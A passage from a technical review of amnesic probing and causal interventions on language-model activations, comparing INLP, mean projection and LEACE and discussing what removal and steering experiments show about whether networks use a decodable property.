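| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing a property hurt BERT's word predictions. Phrase boundaries were easier to decode than dependency labels, yet removing them did no harm when BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in most of BERT's training, prediction accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after they removed phrase starts and to 56.2% after they removed phrase ends. Both drops were slightly larger than when they removed random directions.

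The dependency result is weak for a different reason. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and removing random dimensions was nearly as destructive.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues attached a vector for the correct label to the edited activations and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other useful information along with the dependency labels. This control is lenient because retraining with the labels attached raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

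### Removing fewer directions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with INLP and two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every label. For these three properties, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, and the other two methods removed 41, 45 and 12. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by word accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

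| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions it found for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the network uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE show that the prediction layer uses all three, but the damage is far smaller than the original study suggested.

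Equal averages are the right aim because of a theorem that Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. A linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average activation. Suppose a property has two values, and δ is the difference between their averages. After the evaluator removes a direction *w*, the difference is

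$$\delta' = \delta - (w^\top \delta)\,w$$

which is zero only if *w* points along δ. A trained probe's weights usually don't, because training favors directions with little noise. So removing the probe's own direction usually leaves something for a new probe to find.

The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear probes, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the two groups' averages are equal. For example, if one group's scores are −1, −1 and 2 and the other's are all 0, both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.67 with the second group as the positive class.

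### Refitting the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested how often this happens by training a new probe after removing the old one's direction. There were three tasks, each with a label at every position in a sequence:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: the combined result of all the reorderings of three objects so far, which has six possible values.
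- Bracket depth: how many brackets are still open, up to 10.

Jiang trained a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU) on each task. Each network had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia and Mamba, and used four random seeds throughout.

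Removing the probe's direction almost never removed the property. In 58 of 60 runs with the small networks, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Jiang explains this with a network that stores a binary value *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads only the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe reads *y* from the second. The network's output may collapse or stay the same, depending on which coordinate later layers read, but *y* remains decodable either way. (One direction would have been enough here if Jiang had chosen it by the averages: removing the diagonal direction leaves (0, 0).)

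A small drop after removing one direction is therefore no evidence that the network can do without the property. The same doubt applies to Sharma and colleagues' bracket-sequence transformers, where removing the depth direction had little effect. Jiang argues that a large drop doesn't show that the network needs the property either, because the property is still there after the removal. That is right, but a drop much larger than the one from removing a random direction with similar variance is still evidence that later layers read the removed direction. In Jiang's own tests, removing such random directions eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance.

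Jiang then used INLP to remove directions until a new probe's accuracy fell to chance, up to a maximum of 100 directions (256 for the pretrained models). The table shows each drop as a share of the accuracy above chance.

| Task and network | Layer | Directions removed | Drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | Last | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | Last | 72 | 46% | 0% |
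| Permutations, transformer | Last | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Depth, transformer | First | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Depth, transformer | First | 100 | 93% | 59% |
| Depth, LSTM | Second or third | 32 | 57% | 28% |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | Last three | 140 | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | Last two | 255 | 89% | 1% |

Removing a single direction had caused drops of at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, so Jiang concludes that the larger removal reverses the finding. The size of the reversal is uncertain because an appendix lists single-direction drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, without explaining why these exceed 4.9%.

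The large drops on parity and permutations are also less informative than they look. The probe's target is the label the network has to output, and for most of these networks Jiang removed it at the last layer. Little more than the output layer follows, and that layer is close to a linear probe for the label, so it will usually fail if no linear probe can find the label. The depth results come from earlier layers and are better evidence of use, provided one compares them at 32 directions, before random removal becomes destructive. INLP also removes many more directions than the averages require (one for parity), so some of the damage may come from losing other information.

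In the pretrained models, probes were still above chance in 12 of 16 runs when the budget ran out. Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete removal.

Two of Jiang's other checks apply to any study of this kind. The first is whether the activations vary enough along the probe's direction for removing it to be a fair test. Probes trained on standardized activations can give large weights to coordinates that barely vary. For Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% drop in performance after removing it was uninformative. The second check is whether removal has a larger effect at other layers, because the layer with the best probe is not always the most sensitive one. On bracket depth, the probe on Mamba-130M's last layer was 99.0% accurate, but removing its direction reduced performance by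 only 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

In the same model, swapping the whole activation at the second-to-last layer recovered 97.5% of the score difference on parity and 98.4% on depth. The activation there almost completely determines the answer, even though the probe's direction has little effect near the end of the network.

### When the output doesn't change

For a null result to support the claim that the network doesn't use a property, the edit must have removed the property and the test must have been able to detect an effect. Training a new probe after the edit checks the removal. One of Jiang's Mamba networks passed this check for parity. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new parity probe scored 51.4%, but the network solved the task as well as before. That network therefore didn't need parity to be linearly decodable at that layer, although it may have used a nonlinear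 encoding of parity.

Later layers can also rebuild what the evaluator removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Removing a property from every layer, as Belrose and colleagues do with LEACE, makes it harder to rebuild.

Steering experiments can also produce uninformative null results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model's rate of truthful answers in one condition was already zero before steering, so the test could not have detected a decrease. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tried to steer a model's answers, but the experiment failed its validity check, and they rightly drew no conclusion from it.

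### When performance falls

If removing the probe's directions does more damage than the matched control, later layers depend on something in those directions, which could be the property or something correlated with it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a truth probe's direction changed a model's behavior on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for a set of random features. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior, but not that the model uses it to represent truth.

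The pattern of errors can help show whether the network uses the removed property. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from masked words, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. At 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after, which is the kind of error that losing part of speech should produce.

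### When the output changes as predicted

The best evidence of use is an edit that changes the output in the way the property predicts and leaves other behavior alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, edited whether BERT's activations encoded a singular or a plural subject. They checked each edit with separate probes, trained on different data. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the subject's number, and selectivity measures how little it changed the number of another noun nearby. (This selectivity has nothing to do with control tasks.)

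| Edit at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Remove number (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Push to the opposite number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Push to the opposite number, nonlinear | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 |

Before the edits, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one 98.6% of the time. After the linear push, it almost always gave the wrong form the higher probability, such as "lock" for a singular subject. General damage would more likely have brought its accuracy closer to chance. Removal may have scored low on completeness partly because Canby and colleagues trained the checking probes only on unedited activations, where every subject has a number.

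Pushing activations in both directions is also informative. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) used a difference of averages as the direction, instead of a probe's weights. Adding this direction cut Mistral-7B's tool calls on math problems from 3.90 to 0.56 per problem, and removing it raised them to 4.82. But accuracy fell from 13.3% to 11.8% in both cases, so neither edit affected only tool use.

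Even if an edit changes the output as predicted, the network may not normally use what the probe reads. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an edit can produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally dormant. An edit that improves the network's performance is stronger evidence. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject number to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text but made the model better at choosing the right verb form in sentences designed to test agreement.
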